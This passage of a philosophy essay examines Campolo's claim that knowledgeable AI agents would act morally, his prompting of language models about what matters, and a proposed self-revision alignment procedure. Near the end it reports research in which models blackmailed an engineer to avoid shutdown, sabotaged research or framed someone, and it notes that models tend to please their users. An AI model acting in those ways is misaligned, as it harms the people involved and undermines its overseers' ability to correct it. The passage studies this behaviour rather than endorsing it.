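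pressing: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1

not pressing: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0 = 0

The agent presses, and it would still press if the chance that suffering matters were one in a million. It might lose an enjoyable afternoon by pressing, but that loss would not matter if nothing does.

Campolo compares this argument, with some hesitation, to Huemer's in "An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism" (2013). Huemer argues that because moral realism might be true, and we know some of what it would require of us, we have a reason to do those things. He concludes that this reason is itself an objective moral reason, so at least one exists. A nihilist can answer that this reason applies only to people who want to avoid doing wrong. If so, it depends on a desire and is not objective in Huemer's sense. Campolo's conclusion is about behaviour, and in 2026 he says he is arguing only against acting as if nihilism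 were true. Even if Huemer's reason exists, an agent might ignore it.

A nihilist could also dispute the zeros. Nihilism arguably gives actions no value at all, rather than a value of zero, much as the number seven has no temperature. In that case there is nothing to multiply by 0.99. The agent could ignore nihilism when choosing, as people ignore possibilities that make no difference to a decision, but it would need an extra rule to do so.

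Rival moral views are a harder problem. If the agent also gives a 1% chance to the view that suffering is good, pressing the button is worth 1 − 1 = 0. Campolo replies that the badness of feeling bad supports the view that suffering is bad, and that nothing comparable supports the opposite view. If the agent gives the opposite view only a 0.1% chance, pressing is still worth 0.9. This reply works well against the view that suffering is good, which nobody holds. Egoism is harder to dismiss, and Campolo offers only a "guess" that concern for everyone would seem better supported to an agent whose reasoning has no particular restrictions.

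Very small probabilities can also dominate the calculation. Suppose an agent gives a one-in-a-billion chance to a god who regards one missed prayer as being as bad as a trillion agonies. At 100 units per agony, a prayer has an expected value of 100,000 units, so the agent should pray before pressing the button. Campolo points out that the evidence for different gods conflicts or is missing, so there is no good reason to choose one of them. But the calculation needs only one god that is slightly more probable than its rivals. The agent could ignore tiny probabilities, but it would then need a reason to ignore the god while still acting on the small chance that suffering matters.

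The hardest case is an agent that doesn't care what matters. In *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, which Campolo cites, Elizabeth O'Neill proposes that all biological agents that can represent value share a mechanism that moves them towards an option that might have value when the alternative has none. Even if that is true of animals, a machine could make the same calculation correctly and use it only to predict what philosophers will do. In his 2026 post, Campolo describes an agent that recognises some things as important but never acts on this, and he excludes it from his prediction. He expects most artificial agents to be moved at least occasionally by their conclusions, and thinks they could use those occasions to make themselves act on their conclusions more often.

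Campolo also considers agents whose built-in biases give them permanently different values. He finds it implausible that they would still disagree completely after gaining access to each other's experiences. An agent that could swap its biases for another's would need some reason to keep its own. If it found none, it would decide based on the mere possibility that morality matters. But this last step relies on the wager, so an agent unmoved by the wager could keep its biases.

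### The case against motivating facts

In May 2021 Campolo asked LessWrong readers for the strongest argument they knew for anti-realism. One well-known argument is that moral facts explain nothing, because evolution, upbringing and shared feelings already account for people's moral beliefs. People who agree on every other fact can also still disagree about what is right. The error theorist J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be unlike anything else we know, because just learning about them would give people a motive to act.

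The Humean argument about motivation does not depend on whether moral facts exist. Robertson's *Reasons and Practical Possibility* describes a common thesis that you have a reason to do something only if you can act for that reason. Many of Hume's opponents accept it too. Humeans add that people can act only on considerations connected with something they already want, so reasons differ from one agent to another. A torturer may know exactly how much his victim suffers, and may have chosen his methods because they cause that suffering. Humeans can hate what he does and try to stop him, but they don't think learning more facts must change his mind.

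The reader who questioned the word "bad" also contrasted moral claims with the claim that he has a dog. People can check his house and usually agree about what they find, but he saw no similar way to check whether something is good. Campolo said that researchers may one day map brain states to good and bad feelings. The reader accepted that feelings can be checked, but not that anyone must care about them. He was right to separate knowing about feelings from caring about them, because a perfect map of suffering would show who needed help without giving an indifferent observer a motive to help.

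Anti-realists also doubt that other minds would agree with us about morality. In a discussion of *If realism is false, nothing matters*, one participant argued that an intelligent being with different starting axioms could develop a coherent morality that opposed most of what humans consider good. A commenter on *Free agents* pointed to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Under that approach, morality is a fact about humans and probably would not apply to another intelligent species.

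### Antisocial people and a conscious paperclip maximiser

People who understand others' pain and don't care seem to be counterexamples to Campolo's claim. He replies that they know far less than a conscious agent could. He asks whether the most immoral person you can think of would still act immorally after spending a week going through the worst experiences any human has ever had. He also asks whether that person, after another week experiencing the world as someone who is not antisocial, would take a pill to stay that way.

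Many probably would change after a week of agony, but the cause might be trauma instead of insight. Because Campolo counts experience as knowledge, he would count either as a success. A Humean could agree that the week changed the person but say it did so by giving them a new desire. Campolo also cites Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who argues that the data do not support the view that psychopaths are untreatable. If therapy works by making people more aware of the harm they cause, that would be some evidence for Campolo, though he leaves the question to psychologists. He had earlier told a commenter that such evidence is hard to interpret.

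He then imagines Clipponscious, a conscious AI that wants only to make paper clips. He argues that it must lack some knowledge. It may not know enough about feelings, other minds or the world. It may not know that it could be wrong about paper clips, how to reason from evidence, or how to change its own future behaviour. He thinks that if it knew all of this, it would eventually stop, even if it still liked paper clips.

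A Humean would expect Clipponscious to carry on making paper clips. It could understand suffering, consider that it might be wrong about what matters and know how to rewrite itself, yet decide not to because the change would mean fewer paper clips. In 2026 Campolo himself allows for an agent in which only reasoning about how to make paper clips can affect action. Such an agent would go on making them even if it recognised that other things were more important. This is a large concession, because it means that knowledge is enough to make an agent act morally only if the agent has the right connection between what it thinks and what it does.

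### Orthogonality

Despite these arguments, Campolo does not reject Bostrom's orthogonality thesis outright. In *Free agents* he criticises two exaggerated claims. One is that any agent becomes more ethical as it becomes more intelligent, which he rejects because clever people have done atrocious things. The other is that intelligent agents' values are completely arbitrary, which he rejects by pointing to moral progress and to his example of the schooled robot. He then gives a more modest version of the second claim, that for any goal it is possible to create an intelligent agent with that goal. He calls this essentially a version of Bostrom's thesis, possibly a weaker one, and says it is not easy to refute.

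He also points out that Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a brilliant planner might never grasp those facts. Campolo's claim about conscious agents and the thesis can therefore both be true, but only if a highly intelligent maker of paper clips is unconscious or lacks the relevant knowledge. Campolo has also said that there is no guarantee the thesis is correct.

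Wolfhart Totschnig, a philosopher who commented on a draft of the 2025 post, does reject it. He argues that a superintelligence would pursue a goal that makes sense given its understanding of the world and itself. If there are objective facts about what one ought to do, it would discover them and act on them. But he also considers that its values might come from its own evolution and differ from ours, or that all value might be arbitrary. In that last case, it could adopt a goal at random or do nothing. Campolo takes him to be saying that every general intelligence must work like a free agent, and finds this harder to defend than the modest version of orthogonality.

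Defenders of the orthogonality thesis argue that planning works the same way whatever the goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* imagines aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paper clip. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make many paper clips, so a mind that simply wanted them could do the same planning. *General purpose intelligence* argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, and that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with any goal. Neither argument shows that an agent able to question its goal would keep it.

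*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* makes that objection, asking whether an agent far cleverer than any human would work out that some things aren't worth doing. Bostrom answers that a strong enough standing desire could motivate an agent to do anything, however intelligent it was. The post replies that designers cannot program values directly into an AI. This reply concerns what people can build, so it doesn't show that such an agent is impossible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that inferring likelihood from possibility exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

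*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would refuse to explode because people would die, which nobody expects of an ordinary missile. It suggests that studying the goals of more capable systems may show which kinds of agent arguments for moral realism could influence. Campolo's view in 2026 is similar. He says a well-engineered bomb will explode whatever the truth about moral motivation is, and that what matters is whether an agent questions its own goals.

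### What would count against Campolo

Campolo's fallback claim is that only a certain class of agents would act morally once they knew enough. This class includes at least some humans, who do good because they think it is important, and it might include some AIs that aren't conscious. He thinks the practical strategy would hardly change, since researchers would still build an AI of this kind and then give it knowledge. He admits he can't yet say exactly which properties it would need. He also acknowledges that he may be "very wrong", either because knowledge never produces moral behaviour without empathy or some other incentive, or because all conscious AIs turn out to be selfish.

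An AI that acted morally without moral directives would support Campolo's view, provided it did so for the kind of reason he describes. It would be evidence against his view if people built many different AIs and none ever acted morally without such directives. In 2025 he thought it was too early to conclude anything from past failures, because there had been little progress towards conscious or similar agents.

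The original claim is very hard to refute because it is only that some knowledge would be enough. Campolo can reply that any agent that behaves badly has not learnt enough yet, as he does with antisocial people and, jokingly, with dogs that can't read Kant. His 2026 prediction is easier to test. Given enough time and data, he expects agents whose reasoning about what to do can affect their actions without restriction to reduce suffering and improve wellbeing. He challenges critics to say what they think such agents would do instead. For a failure to count against this prediction, researchers would have to agree beforehand on how much time and data is enough and how to tell whether an agent's reasoning affects its actions.

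## Testing moral naturalism on AI systems

Nobody can check what a perfectly informed agent would do without having one to observe. In *Naturalism and AI alignment* (April 2021), Campolo had proposed building something close to such an agent. He worried that disputes in metaethics may never end, because "morality is subjective" and "morality is objective" often lead people to expect exactly the same observations. Some philosophers are happy to argue without empirical evidence, but Campolo thought AI could supply it. He thought AI had one advantage over anthropology or neuroscience, because researchers could alter the agent and run the experiment again if a result was unclear.

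### Scientist AI

Campolo called the proposed agent Scientist AI. It would form and test theories as a human researcher does, though its makers could leave out emotions and human cognitive biases. It would study an environment containing conscious beings, either the physical world or an accurate simulation. Its makers would later examine its beliefs.

If they found something like "pain is bad" or "well-being is intrinsically valuable", Campolo would count this as evidence for epistemic naturalism, because the machine would have learnt it the same way it learnt physics. If they found nothing moral, or at most a summary of what humans prefer, naturalism would lose credibility. He expected people to dispute the results and hoped that further versions of the agent would bring them closer to agreement.

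Either result would be hard to interpret. A biologist who says that pain is bad for an animal might mean only that pain signals damage and the animal avoids it, which an error theorist can accept. A machine built to predict events might never form moral beliefs, even if some are true, because such beliefs wouldn't improve its predictions.

One reader on the Alignment Forum raised a more practical problem, which was that people who opened up Scientist AI would find one numbered feature connected to another rather than the words "murder is bad". The features might not match any English word, especially in new situations, and there could be a couple of hundred near-equivalents of "murder" that people would struggle to tell apart. Campolo replied that he knew about this problem and that it was why he was more interested in the other agent in his post, which acts on what it learns.

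Campolo's agent at first wants only knowledge. It can have several conflicting goals and give itself new ones, and it treats its own preferences as an unsolved problem. Campolo claimed that if naturalism is correct, some agent of this kind would discover moral facts and act on them, so people could watch what it did instead of decoding its beliefs. He admitted it would be hard to define "act according to what you believe is important" without building in particular values. In the comments he sketched a version with three parts. One adds to a store of knowledge, another searches the store for anything valuable, and the last decides what to do. Even people who would rather align AI with human preferences might learn something from such an agent, if it judged some of those preferences senseless or valued something they had overlooked.

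The same reader still doubted that this agent would do the right thing, and asked whether anyone could find out without building a superintelligence with unknown goals. Campolo thought an agent of roughly human ability might be enough. He said some philosophers already conclude that caring about conscious experience is rational, so an algorithm that worked like their minds would be somewhat aligned. Another reader wrote that every moral theory so far is too vague, depends on the speaker's intuitions, or would lead an AI in control of the world to do something catastrophic, such as killing everyone. This reader asked what would make an AI's philosophical reasoning lead to the truth.

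Campolo answered that a belief is true for a given task if corrupting it makes the AI fail at the task, and true in general if this holds across many tasks. This test works well for beliefs about light, or about which brain states are pleasant. But if someone replaces "agony is bad" with "agony is neutral" and changes nothing else, the AI can still treat people's injuries if asked and predict when they will scream. It fails only at tasks already defined in moral terms. The test can therefore confirm facts about feelings, but not the claim that anti-realists dispute.

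A reader on the EA Forum doubted that there were moral facts to discover but still liked the proposal, because it would use minds different from ours. The systems Campolo eventually tested, however, had learnt from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Asking language models what matters

In *Language models know what matters and the foundations of ethics better than you* (27 April 2026), Campolo describes roughly 20 to 30 exchanges with language models. He questioned Perplexity Deep Research and Grok 4 Expert in August and September 2025, then Gemini 3 Pro Thinking, Olmo 3 32B Think and a modified version of Mistral 24B in December. He usually asked the model to play a very intelligent, unbiased philosopher or observer of the universe who reasons from first principles and ignores other people's opinions unless those opinions are correct. Then he asked whether some things matter more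 than others and are worth doing something about.

The models tended to say yes, and all of them based their answers on suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. They did so even when Campolo asked them to argue both for and against nihilism or relativism before deciding. They sometimes gave similar answers when he asked them only to imagine observing the universe, without telling them how to reason. The short question "Does anything matter?" produced more nihilistic or existentialist replies. The models also argued for nihilism at length when he asked them to.

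Grok's answer to the short question was that nothing matters from a cosmic perspective, and that things matter to people only because people decide they do. Perplexity's answer covered nihilism, existentialism, Stoicism, Buddhism and other views, and ended with the conclusion that people can find or create meaning.

Campolo found one reply that didn't fit the pattern. When he asked Olmo to choose what matters most from four options (a universal rule, reducing suffering, virtue, or nothing), it chose "nothing", partly because suffering would not matter in a universe without sentient life. Campolo points out that our universe does contain sentient life. In a separate chat, he asked Olmo to compare the strongest arguments on each side, and it gave an answer much like the other models'.

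These answers address what matters, not whether it matters independently of anyone's opinion. Grok's answer as an observer of the universe was that relieving suffering is worthwhile, but also that mattering comes from "the perspectives of sentient beings" and that physics gives the universe no purpose. Many anti-realists would agree with all of that. Grok's long and short answers differ more in emphasis than in metaethics.

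Campolo went furthest with Gemini, which he asked to write its own prompt for unbiased moral reasoning. The prompt included instructions to begin by doubting everything and to take error theory seriously. Gemini then used this prompt and concluded that it should follow the principle "The optimization of the Total Integral of Conscious Valence", which roughly means maximizing total good feeling minus total bad feeling. When Campolo asked for advice based on this principle, Gemini's suggestions included a plant-based diet and replacing GDP with a measure of wellbeing. But the prompt had listed "the minimization of suffering" as an example of a possible conclusion, so Gemini had some help reaching this kind of principle.

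### Why the models agree

Companies train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which might lead the models to say that suffering matters because it sounds nicer than saying that nothing does. Campolo doubts that this is the main explanation, since the models gave nihilistic answers to short questions and were willing to argue for nihilism. He also expects the word "consciousness" to be rare in safety training. Models with less safety training gave similar answers. He acknowledges that ruling this explanation out would require testing base models, which have learnt to predict text but have had no further training, and he has not tested any.

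His prompts may also have influenced the answers. Asking a model to be rational and follow the evidence might push it towards moral realism, the writings of effective altruists, or consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Perplexity did cite sources related to effective altruism. Campolo sees some truth in this, but replies that asking for rationality could just as well push a model towards Kant, and that the shorter observer prompts produced similar answers. However, asking a model to imagine looking at the whole universe from outside already asks it to be impartial, and an impartial view is close to one that cares about everyone's suffering.

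Campolo finds it more plausible that the models average the moral philosophy in their training data, where almost every view except nihilism gives suffering some importance. His main objection to this explanation is that people have written most about Aristotle and Kant, so the average should favour virtue or duty. When he asked Perplexity and Grok to answer as the average philosopher, they gave more space to justice and other values. But a model need not give equal weight to everything in its training data. If asked to answer as a philosopher who reasons from first principles and distrusts convention, it may draw mainly on authors who write that way, including many utilitarians, while "Does anything matter?" may lead it to draw mainly on existentialists. Campolo also argues that models do not simply repeat what is most common in the data, since different wordings get different answers, but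 different wordings also make different texts relevant.

Campolo can't rule out that the models lack the intelligence to notice a mistake, or that human writing contains a bias no model could overcome. To show how data can mislead, he imagines replacing "horse" with "unicorn" in much of a model's training text, so that it describes unicorns as ordinary animals. He adds that a robot that could touch real horses would be harder to deceive. But it isn't clear what the robot could touch to find out whether suffering is bad as well as unpleasant, and this is a problem for naturalism.

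Campolo favours the explanation that the models reason about how the world works. They know that some animals are conscious and can suffer, and they conclude that a world where all these animals are healthy and happy is better than one where they are all in severe pain. He asks why a model that understands nearly everything else should have a blind spot for ethics. One possible reason is that developers can train models on mathematics and science problems whose answers they can check, but can correct a model that is wrong about what matters only by comparing its answers with what people think.

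How far the answers support naturalism depends on how likely they would be if naturalism were false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Scientist AI which had never read human writing would come to believe "pain is bad" with probability 60% if naturalism is true and 10% if it is false. A language model, which has read countless people saying that pain is bad, might say so with probability 95% if naturalism is true and 90% if it is false. Someone who starts out 50% confident in naturalism should then update as follows:

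after Scientist AI: 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86%

after the language model: 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

Campolo thinks the models' answers are evidence against moral scepticism, though he finds it hard to judge how strong. If the numbers are anything like these, the evidence is very weak.

### The independent-alignment procedure

A model's moral conclusions could be useful even if they prove nothing about metaethics. Campolo uses the term "independent alignment" for steering a model by its own reasoned conclusions about what matters, instead of by moral rules or examples given to it. In a follow-up post later in 2026, the practical counterpart to *From wantons to moral agents*, he proposes a way to do this:

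1. Developers take an ordinary base model or train a new one on data without moral philosophy or politics.
2. They train it to reason about a wide range of problems, from common sense to complex science, including some that need guesswork. They leave out ethical dilemmas.
3. They ask it for the strongest argument that some things matter and the strongest argument that good and bad are human inventions. The model compares them, decides how to act, and suggests a change to itself that reflects its reasoning as well as its conclusion.
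4. People read the suggestion and make the change if it seems thoughtful and sensible. It might be a standing instruction or an entirely new training procedure.
5. They repeat the process until further changes make little difference to the model's behaviour.

Campolo wants the result to be a chatbot that gives moral advice. He expects it to improve as models become better at reasoning. For example, engineers might wrongly think an answer is safe and never train the model to avoid it, but a cleverer model could foresee the harm and answer differently. He also expects a model that recognises its moral uncertainty to be more cautious than one that maximises a fixed goal.

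Even with moral philosophy and politics removed, the data would still teach a model what people call bad, through novels, news reports and advice to parents. The procedure also does not guarantee that the model will stop changing at a good point. Two models with different initial biases might settle on different values.

Human review is another difficulty, as Campolo's own example of an AI built in 1500 shows most clearly. Suppose the model concludes that witch hunts are terrible and suggests changing itself to oppose them. Reviewers who approve of witch hunts may not find this sensible, and if they reject the change, the procedure preserves the error that Campolo wants AI to correct. But if they have to accept whatever the model suggests, they can't stop it when it has reasoned badly. The model could try to persuade them, but then most of the benefit would come from its arguments, which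 it could offer without changing itself.

### The demonstration on Claude

Campolo demonstrated only the third step, in a single conversation with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which already had moral training from Anthropic. He asked it to reason as a nearly omniscient observer with a "View from Nowhere".

Claude supported the view that some things matter by arguing that pain is bad because of how it feels, and that this explains why creatures want to avoid it. It thought it far from obvious that someone who suffers intensely would be fine just because they had been rewired to say, sincerely, "I don't mind". Against the view, Claude gave an evolutionary debunking argument. It decided that this was a reason to distrust moral intuitions but did not show that there are no moral facts, because evolution also shaped people's other ways of knowing, and science can correct their mistakes.

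Claude arrived at what it called "perspectival moral realism", the view that once conscious beings exist, there are real facts about what is good or bad for them. It thought there were probably no moral facts independent of all minds. It also used a form of the wager against nihilism. But it conceded that it had not fully justified the step from "bad for the being who suffers" to "others have reason to ...", which Humeans dispute.

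Campolo advises against mentioning moral realism and moral scepticism in the prompt, so that established categories constrain the model less. Yet his prompt to Claude named error theory. *The View from Nowhere* is also the title of a 1986 book in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that pain is bad whoever feels it. Claude's answer was competent, but it consisted largely of standard arguments from the literature, including Mackie's argument that objective values would be strange. A model that had read the debate could be expected to give such an answer whether or not it had worked out anything for itself.

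The change Claude suggested impressed Campolo most. Gemini had given itself a fixed principle, which might fail in a case it had not considered. Claude instead wrote a long text to place before a user's request, telling the model to reason carefully, be honest and remain open to being wrong. When Campolo asked about alternatives, such as changing Anthropic's constitution, Claude replied that its text could have only a marginal effect and that changing the training would do more. It expressed unease about recommending humility and then training a model to hold particular moral conclusions, so it proposed training habits of reasoning instead. Campolo does not report testing how a model behaves with Claude's text, and he has not carried out the full procedure.

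Campolo challenges sceptics to give a frontier model their best argument and get it to reach a different conclusion about how to act. But he says he wouldn't be shocked if a model switched between realism and anti-realism depending on the wording, because models tend to please their users. If so, neither side can rely much on a model's answer.

### Whether moral reasoning changes conduct

A model can also say that something is wrong and do it anyway. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied models in fictional situations where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Models that chose blackmail often first noted that it was ethically questionable, then decided that their assigned goal mattered more.

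The Anthropic researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Some of the data showed an assistant refusing similar temptations. For one version of these examples, the researchers added instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values, then removed the instructions before training. In another dataset, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice.

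| Training data | Average rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Refusals, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice data support one part of Campolo's approach. The model was trained only to discuss other people's dilemmas, but it also behaved better when it faced temptation itself. It did better on a broader test of alignment than the models trained on refusals. Training a model on explanations of moral reasons can therefore affect how it acts in quite different situations, as independent alignment requires.

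But Anthropic guided the reasons by having Claude revise each answer, in the final rewrite, to fit the relevant part of the company's constitution. Without this step, most of the improvement disappeared. The rewrite may have helped partly by making the answers better argued, so the result doesn't prove that the constitution's particular values were essential. Still, the researchers succeeded by training on ethical dilemmas with carefully prepared answers, which Campolo's second step excludes. They also warn that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

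In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues reduced a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. Models trained this way gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". This matters for Campolo's tests because he usually asked models to take on a persona. The views they expressed as an unbiased observer may not guide them when they have a task to finish.

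Researchers would also need to distinguish moral reasoning from predicting what people would say, since a model can give the right verdict on a familiar case just by knowing the usual answer. Philosophers have begun to test models' moral abilities more systematically. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes the work of a moral philosopher who wanted philosophy to lead the research, and whose lab released its first proper evaluation in May 2025.

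The most informative test of Campolo's claim would be one where the usual answer is wrong. If a model trained only on writing from before 1500 condemned witch hunts with arguments that appear nowhere in its data, averaging what it had read could not easily explain the result. There may be too little writing from that period to train a capable model, so researchers could instead remove a newer moral idea from modern data, such as concern for the suffering of wild animals, and see whether a model trained on the rest arrives at it.
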